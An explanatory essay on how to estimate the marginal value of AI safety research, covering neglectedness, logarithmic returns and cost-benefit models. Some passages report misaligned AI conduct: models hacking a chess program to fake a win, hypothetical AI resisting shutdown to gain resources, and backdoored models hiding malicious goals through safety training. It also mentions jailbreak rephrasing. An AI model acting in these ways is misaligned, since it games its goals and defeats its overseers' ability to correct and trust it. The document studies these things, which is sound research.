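# The Expected Social Value of AI Safety Research, and Why Some Problems Are Under-Researched

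## The question and the argument in outline

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that well-chosen safety research does more good per unit of effort than most other research, because the stakes are high, researchers can make progress on some of the problems, and few people are employed to work on them. Critics dispute all of this. Some think the dangers are exaggerated, while others think they are so severe that research alone cannot contain them.

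The disagreement is about whether AI safety is a good use of a foundation's next grant or a researcher's next year, when either could go to any field. The answer depends on how much that extra grant or year would achieve. Someone can answer yes without believing that AI does more harm than good, or that every safety project is worth funding.

### Social, expected and marginal value

When a household in a terraced street has its chimney swept, it lowers its own risk of fire. That is the private value of the sweeping, and it is what the household pays for. The sweeping also makes the neighbours safer, and its social value includes both their benefit and the household's.

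Expected value is a way to measure benefits that may never arrive. If a pipe has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting each year, and a burst does £5,000 of damage, the expected loss is £50 a year. A valve that halves the chance of a burst is worth £25 a year in expectation, although in most years it makes no difference. Expected social value is the sum of the benefits to everyone affected in each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome.

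Marginal value is the value that the next unit of money or labour adds, as opposed to the average value of all the units spent so far. Suppose one lifeguard on a beach prevents eight drownings a year, a second prevents one more, and a third prevents none. The average is three per lifeguard, but a fourth would probably add nothing. A funder needs the marginal figure, which can be low even in a field with an excellent record.

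### What AI safety research covers

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI systems. This includes work on algorithmic bias, leaks of private data and misinformation, as well as work on AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape human control. It still excludes a good deal of work that isn't mainly meant to reduce harm, such as philosophical work on whether an authority that relies on AI holds its power legitimately, or the invention of new forms of political representation.

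Two narrower definitions of AI safety are common. One says the field is only, or mainly, about catastrophes from future systems. The other treats it as a branch of safety engineering, so that only work using engineers' methods counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject both. They point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it learned from. Separating present from catastrophic harms would therefore divide a single problem. The engineering definition would exclude theoretical work on whether capable AI agents would have reasons to seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also address the worry that a broad field would draw resources away from work on catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes should earn its place on merit, and they suspect it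 would not come out ahead.

The broad definition is the better starting point for a question about value because it leaves open which harms deserve the next grant. But much of the literature uses the narrow, catastrophic sense, and it is easy to switch between the two without noticing. For example, someone might base the stakes on human extinction but cite work on content filters as evidence of progress. An estimate of value has to take the stakes, the spending and the results from the same body of research.

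### The dangers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, describes fairly familiar accidents in which AI systems invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice. AI agents, which act with little supervision, leave people less time to step in.

Misuse is harm that people do with a working system. Criminal and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

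A system may also pursue an aim that its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two small examples. Researchers asked some AI models to win at chess, and the models hacked the game program so that it declared checkmate. In a simple video game, an AI had always met a coin on its way to the finish. When the coin lay elsewhere, the AI kept veering towards it and sometimes lost the race. The fear is that a far more capable system with the wrong aim might seek resources and freedom from shutdown at people's expense, because these help with almost any long-term aim. The worst outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025,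 judged that the systems of that time could not yet bring about a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities such as autonomous operation.

### Practical safety engineering and precautions

Practical safety engineering tries to ensure that the systems companies are now building and using are reliable, secure and contained. One of its problems is adversarial robustness. Users can still get harmful outputs from a guarded system by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and researchers are looking for defences that withstand these attempts. Another problem is anomaly detection, in which a monitoring program flags inputs or behaviour outside the range the system can handle, so that the system can stop or an operator can step in before something goes wrong.

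Research on precautions for highly capable systems studies, in advance, dangers that arise only or mainly when AI systems match or exceed people at most tasks. One such problem, scalable oversight, is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot judge. In the method known as debate, a second system, often a copy of the first, challenges the first system's answer, and a human who could not have assessed the answer alone decides which side defended itself better. Researchers test such methods on tasks where the model is more capable than a lay person but less capable than an expert. The lay person supervises the model, and the expert then checks how well the supervision worked. A second problem is how to detect aims that a system conceals. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built models with simple malicious goals and put them through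 state-of-the-art safety training. The models could appear harmless afterwards while still having those goals.

The two sorts of work often share methods, since both rely heavily on experiments with today's models. Precautions also depend on an assumption that Harding and Kirk-Giannini stress, which is that lessons from current models will carry over to later ones that may have different designs.

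If practical engineering and precautions are both neglected, the causes may differ. A company whose product fails loses customers, so it has a reason to pay for practical engineering, which is neglected where the benefit goes to somebody else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one firm that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In the model, competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, whereas the supplier may invest too little because others keep part of the gain. This result is theoretical, but it makes a blanket claim that competition leaves safety underfunded hard to defend. The fear of losing customers mostly doesn't lead companies to pay for precautions, because the accident has not happened and the benefit would go to everyone, including people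 not yet born.

### Five premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a precedent for taking the subject premise by premise. He split the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a rough probability. His overall estimate was 5%, which he later raised to above 10%. The case for *research* needs different premises, since a danger can be real and research on it useless:

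1. The possible harm from AI systems is very large.
2. The probability of that harm is not negligible.
3. Research can lower that probability.
4. Others will not do the research anyway, or not in time.
5. The side effects of the research do not cancel its benefit.

Therefore the next unit of effort in AI safety research has high expected social value.

These are all matters of degree, and the first four roughly multiply together. A huge harm can make up for a small probability, but if the research achieves nothing, the other factors can't make up for that.

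An early version of the argument relied mostly on premises 1 and 2. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) started from a gross world product of $70 trillion a year. Assuming no growth and a 3% annual discount rate, it valued all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion. It spread a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe evenly over a century, assumed that the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that value, and concluded that insurance against it was worth at least $200 billion a year. The 10% estimate came from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford and covered new technologies in general, not AI alone. More importantly, the $200 billion is the value of removing the whole risk, so estimating the value of one more grant also requires premises 3 to 5.

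### Which premise the critics reject

Few people deny premise 1, that the possible harm is very large, though some would welcome AI systems that displaced humanity, seeing them as worthy successors. A more common position is that the harms will be large but familiar. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect entrenched discrimination, job losses and mass surveillance, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

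They mainly dispute premise 2, that the probability is not negligible. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. In their view, a robot that ignored traffic laws because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly would be redesigned long before anyone let it make important decisions. They add that nobody can ground a probability of AI catastrophe, because there is neither a class of similar past events nor a precise model. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. This range supports their point, but it also gives little reason to accept any one number, including zero.

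AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting speculative risks aside as a category. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example supports this objection. Early in 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurement then resolved the question. A speculative risk can therefore be an excellent reason for research. Narayanan and Kapoor do ask for more funding for research on AI risks, especially on neglected questions such as how criminals and other attackers actually use AI.

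Some of the people most worried about AI dispute premise 3, that research can lower the probability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes holding back AI systems far more capable than people. It argues against relying on advanced AI to do the safety research, because although more capable systems would do it better, building them adds to the risk the research is meant to reduce. It also argues that defensive technology would not be enough, since attackers may gain the lead at first even where defenders win in the end. On this view, the next unit of effort should go to stopping or slowing development. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt premise 3 for a different kind of research, training models to refuse misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would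 put the money into email filters and other defences outside the model.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a milder doubt, that decisive evidence on how hard misalignment is to fix cannot exist before sufficiently capable systems do. It also notes that many commentators see safety research advancing more slowly than AI capabilities. This could be because the problem is hard to make progress on, which would weaken premise 3, or because too little work has gone into it, which would support premise 4.

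Premise 4, that others will not do the research anyway or in time, concerns the research's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Optimists about markets reject this premise. They argue that nobody would buy a cleaning robot that tried to overpower its owner, so companies have every reason to fix the fault themselves. 80,000 Hours reply that a sophisticated system might hide its aims well enough to pass as a good product. The optimists' argument seems stronger than this reply for faults that customers can see, but weaker for faults that stay hidden until late. Even if companies would eventually fix a fault, it may matter when they do. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #193* quoted a warning in Anthropic's share-offering document that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress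 attributable to AI. A company selling shares has reasons both to disclose risks and to advertise progress, so the warning is weak evidence of a date, but it is a reason not to assume that decades remain.

Those who reject premise 5 think that the side effects may cancel the benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, support safety research but warn that some of it doubles as capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Training a model on what users prefer can look like teaching it human values, but users prefer cleverer models, so the training may mostly make the model cleverer. They also mention the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and so hastens release. A sharper charge appears in *AISN #86*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter from November 2026, which reports a statement with more than 1,000 signatories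 accusing Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence while projecting a false image of responsibility. The Center led the statement, so its newsletter is not a neutral source. The charge is also against a company's whole strategy, so it counts against safety research only to the extent that the research gives such a company staff, credibility or speed.

### What "under-researched" means

Problem A is under-researched relative to problem B if moving a unit of effort from B to A would raise expected social value. This is true when *m*<sub>A</sub>, the expected social value of the next unit spent on A, is greater than *m*<sub>B</sub>, the expected social value the same unit would have produced in B. Whether A is under-researched therefore depends on where the effort comes from. A grant taken from a fruitful vaccine programme must produce more value on A to justify the move than one taken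 from a crowded field with little left to find.

Low spending on a problem does not show that it is under-researched. Hardly anyone funds work on perpetual motion machines, and another $1 million would achieve nothing. Dividing the size of a problem by its funding does not settle the question either. Suppose problem A causes 1,000 deaths a year and receives $1 million, while problem B causes 100 deaths a year and receives $100 million. Deaths per dollar spent are a thousand times higher for A. But if another $1 million would reduce deaths from A by 0.001% and deaths from B by 0.5%, it would save 0.01 lives a year if spent on A and 0.5 if spent on B, so B is the under-researched problem.

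Hendrycks and Mazeika accordingly have researchers weigh importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives, and it is an indicator because the first workers in a field tend to take the easiest gains. Tractability is how much a given proportional increase in effort would reduce the problem. Headcounts measure only neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, while the Nature Conservancy, one environmental organisation, employs 3,000 to 4,000. 80,000 Hours also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. In the same survey, a majority said alignment, the task of giving systems the aims their makers intend, was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Their answer bears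 on tractability and is a reason to expect less from each extra researcher than the headcounts alone would suggest.

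## How the value of extra research is calculated

Suppose a dam has a 2% chance of failing during its life, and a failure would kill 5,000 people. A £3 million study of the foundations would let engineers cut that chance by a tenth, saving 0.02 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 10 lives in expectation. Drilling for the study weakens the wall slightly, which causes one death in expectation. The study therefore saves 9 lives on net, or 3 for every £1 million.

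The same calculation works for research on any danger:

value per unit of cost = (*p* × *r* × *L* − *H*) ÷ *C*

- *p* is the probability of the harm without the extra work, a plain number between 0 and 1.
- *r* is the share of that probability that the extra work removes, also a plain number.
- *L* is the size of the loss, in lives, years of life or money.
- *H* is the expected harm from the work's side effects, in the same unit as *L*.
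- *C* is the cost, in money or in researcher-years (one person working for a year).

The term *p* is the danger that would remain after other people's work, without the extra research. If existing programmes will reduce a 10% danger to 4%, *p* for a new grant is 4%. The term *r* is the share of *p* that the extra research removes, not a number of percentage points, so removing a tenth of a 4% danger lowers it by 0.4 percentage points.

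Carlsmith's estimates for AI are estimates of *p*. The term *r* is harder to estimate because it depends on how much effort has already gone into a problem and how progress responds to effort.

### Three ratios

The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, or ITN, breaks the calculation into pieces that may be easier to estimate. In the version that 80,000 Hours uses, each factor is a ratio:

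importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the three factors are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" cancels between the first two and "% increase in resources" cancels between the last two, leaving good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, so solving 1% of the problem saves 100 lives a year. Suppose also that a 1% increase in research spending would solve 0.05% of the problem. If current spending is $20 million, an extra $1 million is a 5% increase and would save 100 (importance) × 0.05 (tractability) × 5 (neglectedness) = 25 lives a year. In the earlier formula, importance corresponds to *p* × *L*, and tractability and neglectedness together correspond to *r* ÷ *C*. None of the three factors covers *H*, so side effects must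 be subtracted separately.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores the factors on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold increase. Readers can therefore add the scores instead of multiplying the factors.

The essay *Against neglectedness* objects that the quantities which cancel in the framework add nothing, so it is just good done per dollar "in fancy clothing". The essay adds that the framework requires dividing by zero for a problem nobody has worked on. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025), a self-described draft, replies that the product is the chain rule of calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape and doesn't assume diminishing returns. Both points seem right, and together they mean that the framework is true by definition, so it can't show that any problem deserves money without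 a further claim about how progress depends on effort.

### Logarithmic returns

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. They are logarithmic when each doubling of total effort produces the same amount of progress. In that case, the value of the next unit of effort is proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* is the effort already spent.

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2014) built on this rule, which Cotton-Barratt had defended by assuming that we don't know how difficult a problem is. In his model, a problem has a fixed difficulty and is solved once total effort reaches it. Nobody knows the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten, so a reasonable rough approximation is to give each doubling of effort the same probability of solving the problem.

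Suppose solving a problem could take anything from one researcher-year to about a million, and each doubling of total work in that range is equally likely to produce the solution. The range contains about twenty doublings, so each has a 5% chance. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 has the same chance of success as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but the second takes ten times as much work, so each researcher-year adds a tenth as much. Failure so far rules out the easier possibilities, which raises the chance that each remaining doubling will succeed. With that correction, growing from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 without success cuts the value of the next researcher-year to between a sixth and a seventh of what it was.

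Cotton-Barratt gets a similar result for a whole field with many problems if their difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers take the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort produces about the same value. He also modeled researchers working on all the problems at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 lowered the marginal return by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under the logarithmic rule. With 200 such problems, the factor was 1.9.

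The historical evidence loosely fits the rule. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although drug research may have slowed for other reasons. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but a square-root curve in young ones. The study counted first-rate contributors, an uncertain measure of progress.

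How much a field's growth reduces the value of another researcher depends on whether returns are logarithmic or square-root. Suppose the next researcher in a small field does 30 times as much good as the next researcher in a rival field. If the small field grows tenfold, while its importance and the rival field stay the same, the advantage falls to 3 times under logarithmic returns and about 9.5 times under square-root returns. In both cases, another researcher would still do more good in the field that grew, although it is much less neglected than before.

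Logarithmic returns also imply a specific gap between average and marginal value. In a field that has grown from 10 researcher-years to 1,000, the average researcher-year achieved between four and five times as much as the next one will.

If returns are logarithmic, tractability varies less than one might expect. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, and few problems that easy are left. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Most solvable problems seem easier than that. Importance and neglectedness can vary by much more, so they usually determine how problems rank.

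The essay makes an exception for problems with no plan of attack, such as teleportation. It is unsettled whether this exception covers AI alignment. According to a comment under the essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, saw no promising way to approach the core problem. If that is right, the small number of researchers is a poor guide to what another researcher would achieve on the core problem, though it may still be a fair guide for monitoring or containment.

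### Where the assumption fails

The 1/*z* rule overstates the value of early spending on problems with a large fixed cost. Nobody had spent anything on a COVID-19 vaccine when the disease appeared, so the rule would have made the first few dollars enormously valuable. Another comment on the same essay points out that going from $1 million to $2 million gave no appreciable chance of vaccinating billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion did. Until total spending covers the fixed cost, a small grant is worth little unless it attracts larger ones.

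Other problems have roughly constant returns. With a heap of rubbish in the garden, for example, each payment to a haulier removes about the same amount until the heap is gone. Earlier payments don't affect the value of the next one, so neglectedness is irrelevant.

There is more disagreement about all-or-nothing problems, which yield hardly any benefit until someone puts the last piece in place. The examples in *Against neglectedness* include eliminating an infectious disease and designing a safe AI, if any flaw in the design would still be catastrophic. If the solution takes a fixed amount of work, the last hour contributes as much as the first, so extra work is worth no less in a crowded field than in an empty one. Cotton-Barratt's model is also all-or-nothing, but its expected returns diminish because nobody knows how much work the solution will take. The disagreement is therefore about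 how much planners know. They may know roughly how many villages a vaccination campaign has yet to reach, but they rarely know how much work an open research question still needs. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, which gives open questions in AI alignment as an example, warns that treating a guess about difficulty as certain overstates the expected value of extra work.

Returns can also rise for a while. Early researchers may have to find out which problems are easy, or build the tools that make them easy, so later researchers achieve more. *Against neglectedness* adds that an established organisation can take on projects that would be too risky for a new one.

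Money and people may also raise each other's productivity. A commenter on that essay suggests measuring effective effort as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. Under this formula, quadrupling funding while the staff stays the same doubles the effective effort that one more researcher adds. But with logarithmic returns, the researcher's value doesn't change, because total effective effort has also doubled and each additional unit is worth half as much. More money makes new researchers more valuable only if returns to effective effort diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

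### Neglectedness as an indicator

People may neglect a problem because it is hopeless, as with perpetual motion. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations working on it, so donors had nowhere to send money. In such cases, the lack of existing work raises the score for neglectedness but is also evidence of low tractability. Multiplying the two scores as though they were independent exaggerates the value of the work.

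People neglect problems for many reasons. *Against neglectedness* criticizes the use of neglect as an indicator, but it supplies some evidence for this. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, only 4 appeared to focus on factory farming, which the paper describes as by far the most important near-term problem in the area. Donors to these charities were evidently not choosing by the number of animals they could help. If effort doesn't follow value, a lack of effort is weak evidence that a problem is hopeless. Anyone who treats neglect as a good sign should have some explanation of why others stayed away.

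The second objection is that counts of effort depend on where someone draws the boundary of a problem. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), an essay on back-of-the-envelope calculations of this kind, shows how to exploit this, using the example of a plan to vaccinate 100 people. Someone could redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance would rise about a thousandfold, while neglectedness would hardly change, because hardly anyone was working on the added cases. If tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the plan would then look at least ten times better, although the money would still go to the same 100 people.

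People can make the same mistake without intending to deceive. Someone who wants governments and companies to make better decisions might estimate importance from all the good that better decisions would do, but count only the people who describe their work as improving decisions. That count would leave out civil service training, auditing and much else. For AI, the same mistake would be comparing the harm from all AI systems with the number of technical alignment researchers, even though, according to the essay, no amount of their work could reduce the risk from rogue AI agents to nearly zero.

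The remedy in *ITN 201* is to choose the type of work first, count all the effort of that type, and credit it only with the harm it could prevent. A narrow boundary around a single solution can also be legitimate. Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argue that a well-funded problem may have a promising solution that hardly anyone is pursuing. In that case, the estimate should use the importance of that solution, not that of the whole problem.

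*ITN 201* recommends the framework for narrow, well-defined problems that are similar to each other, such as malaria and diabetes. For broad or speculative problems, it is often better to ask what a specific grant would pay for and estimate the result directly. Estimating *r* this way requires knowledge of the project but avoids measuring an entire field.

### Counterfactual effect and replaceability

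If one team doesn't solve a problem, another usually will later. Cotton-Barratt therefore counts the benefit of extra research as the benefit of having the solution sooner. In a field that spends $50 million a year, an extra $1 million brings the solution forward by a fiftieth of a year, or about a week. The extra money is therefore worth a week of the solution's benefits.

He assumes that the field's spending grows steadily and that the probability of success is spread evenly over doublings. The expected benefit of an extra dollar is then roughly

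*P* × *B* ÷ (*R* × ln *g*)

where *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, *R* is current annual spending, and *P* is the chance of a solution by the time total effort has grown by a factor *g*. For nuclear fusion he put in a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion and an even chance of success by the time effort had grown a hundredfold. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so the answer is about $22 for every dollar spent. He offered the inputs as rough guesses. The result isn't very sensitive to *g*, and if success took ten thousand times the effort instead of a hundred, it would fall only to about $11.

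The field's growth rate doesn't appear in this formula because two effects roughly cancel. If two fields have the same annual budget, the faster-growing one has spent less in total, so an extra dollar is more likely to solve its problem soon. But others were also likely to solve it soon without that dollar, which makes the dollar less valuable.

A deadline changes the calculation. Suppose a method for detecting concealed aims is useful only if it exists before a certain AI system does. Finding it a week earlier then helps only if it would otherwise have come just too late. If the field has a 5% chance per year of finding the method around the deadline, the extra $1 million has a 0.1% chance of making the difference. If it does, the benefit equals all the harm the method prevents. This model is often better for precautions, and it makes the value of a grant depend heavily on when the deadline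 falls.

A grant can also affect what other funders do. It can attract them by showing that a field is promising, or lead them to withdraw because the best projects already have money. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that other funders don't respond. If a $1 million grant causes another funder to move $400,000 elsewhere, the field gains $600,000, and the grant's value also includes whatever the $400,000 achieves in its new use.

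The corresponding issue for jobs is replaceability. Suppose a safety laboratory has one post. Its preferred candidate would do work worth 10 units there or 4 in her present job. The runner-up would do work worth 8 units at the laboratory or 5 elsewhere. If the preferred candidate accepts, the two produce 10 + 5 = 15 units, and if she declines, they produce 8 + 4 = 12. Her counterfactual effect is therefore 3 units, although her work at the laboratory is worth 10. If the laboratory would otherwise have left the post empty, her effect would be 10 − 4 = 6 units.

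## What is at stake for people alive today

Some arguments for preventing human extinction depend on the value of generations not yet born. Many people don't accept that it would be a loss if those generations never existed, so it matters whether premises 1 and 2 hold if we count only people alive today. Economists put a price on small risks of death, and a few have applied that price to the risk from AI.

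### The price of a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from what people or governments pay for small reductions in the risk of death, either by asking people directly or by observing choices such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. American government agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

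*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this figure to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive within the next ten or twenty years, people can spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5% to 10% of income a year. This estimate assumes that the spending is certain to remove the whole risk, so it must be adjusted for how much of the risk money can remove.

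Jones was inspired by Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid the disease. Jones reasoned that if AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile, though he grants that nobody showed that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work on the pandemic, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid it altogether, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts the parallel. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* points out that Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would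 buy.

### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of several years, everyone dies with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being that consumption brings now, *V* is the well-being of the rest of life, and *β* discounts the future. Spending is at its best level when

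*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the well-being lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption, and the right side is the value of the extra safety that the dollar buys. Jones rearranges this into

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year, so *v* is about 180. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η* and 1% for *δ*, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

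For a fuller calculation, Jones has to specify how the risk responds to money. In the baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending and arrives in ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Jones also changes one assumption at a time:

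| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
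| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |

The best level of spending can fall when spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove four-fifths of the removable risk, the best level is below the baseline because less money is enough to remove most of that risk.

The best amount to spend is sometimes zero. Jones's rule of thumb multiplies three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar spent costs more than it is worth. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It drops below 1 if the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth as large, or if the initial risk is 0.1%.

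Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations. Each drew an initial risk between 0% and 2%, a removable share between none and all, an effectiveness between 0% and 99%, a life value between $5 million and $15 million, and a period between 5 and 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and exactly zero in 33.1%. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is over $310 billion a year. In his August 2025 slides, he calls a smaller figure, $100 billion, straightforward to justify.

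### A problem with the units

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or roughly $134,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life, or about a quarter of the cost.

The discrepancy seems to arise because the calculation includes ten years of the spending's effect but compares the value of life with only one year's cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. With the other inputs unchanged, the risk would have to exceed about 2.4% before any spending was worthwhile. The best level would also be zero in most of the simulations, so the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is usually justified doesn't follow from these inputs.

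Safety research can still be a good investment after this correction, because the baseline pessimistically assumes that about $31 trillion would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, a $1 billion programme breaks even if it saves 100 American lives in expectation, which means lowering each American's risk by 1 in 3.4 million. That is two to three times the effect that the baseline assumes for the first $1 billion. A well-chosen research programme could plausibly reduce risk by much more per dollar than the average for an economy-wide effort, but Jones's model contains no evidence for this.

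### An ordinary cost-benefit test

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They mainly use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

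Shulman and Thornley then cost a package of measures, which includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with inputs chosen to be unfavourable, the package passes:

1. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
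2. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a 7% annual discount rate cuts its value to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

Their preferred estimate is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. At the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits of that reduction are over $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

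AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the effect of that part separately, so the package could be worth its cost even if the AI part isn't. The pandemic measures have support that the AI measures lack, because they would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid-19. One estimate puts that pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. Governments can estimate this chance from past pandemics, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes.

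We can still calculate what the AI part would have to achieve. On the unfavourable inputs, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by about 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's figure for AI corresponds to a risk of about 1% a decade, so the work would have to remove roughly 1/700 of that risk. This is a modest requirement if Ord is right. But his figure covers any existential catastrophe, including one that leaves people alive under the permanent control of AI systems, while Shulman and Thornley treat it as the chance that most people die. The more likely people are to survive such a catastrophe, the more their calculation overstates the deaths.

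### What the calculations assume

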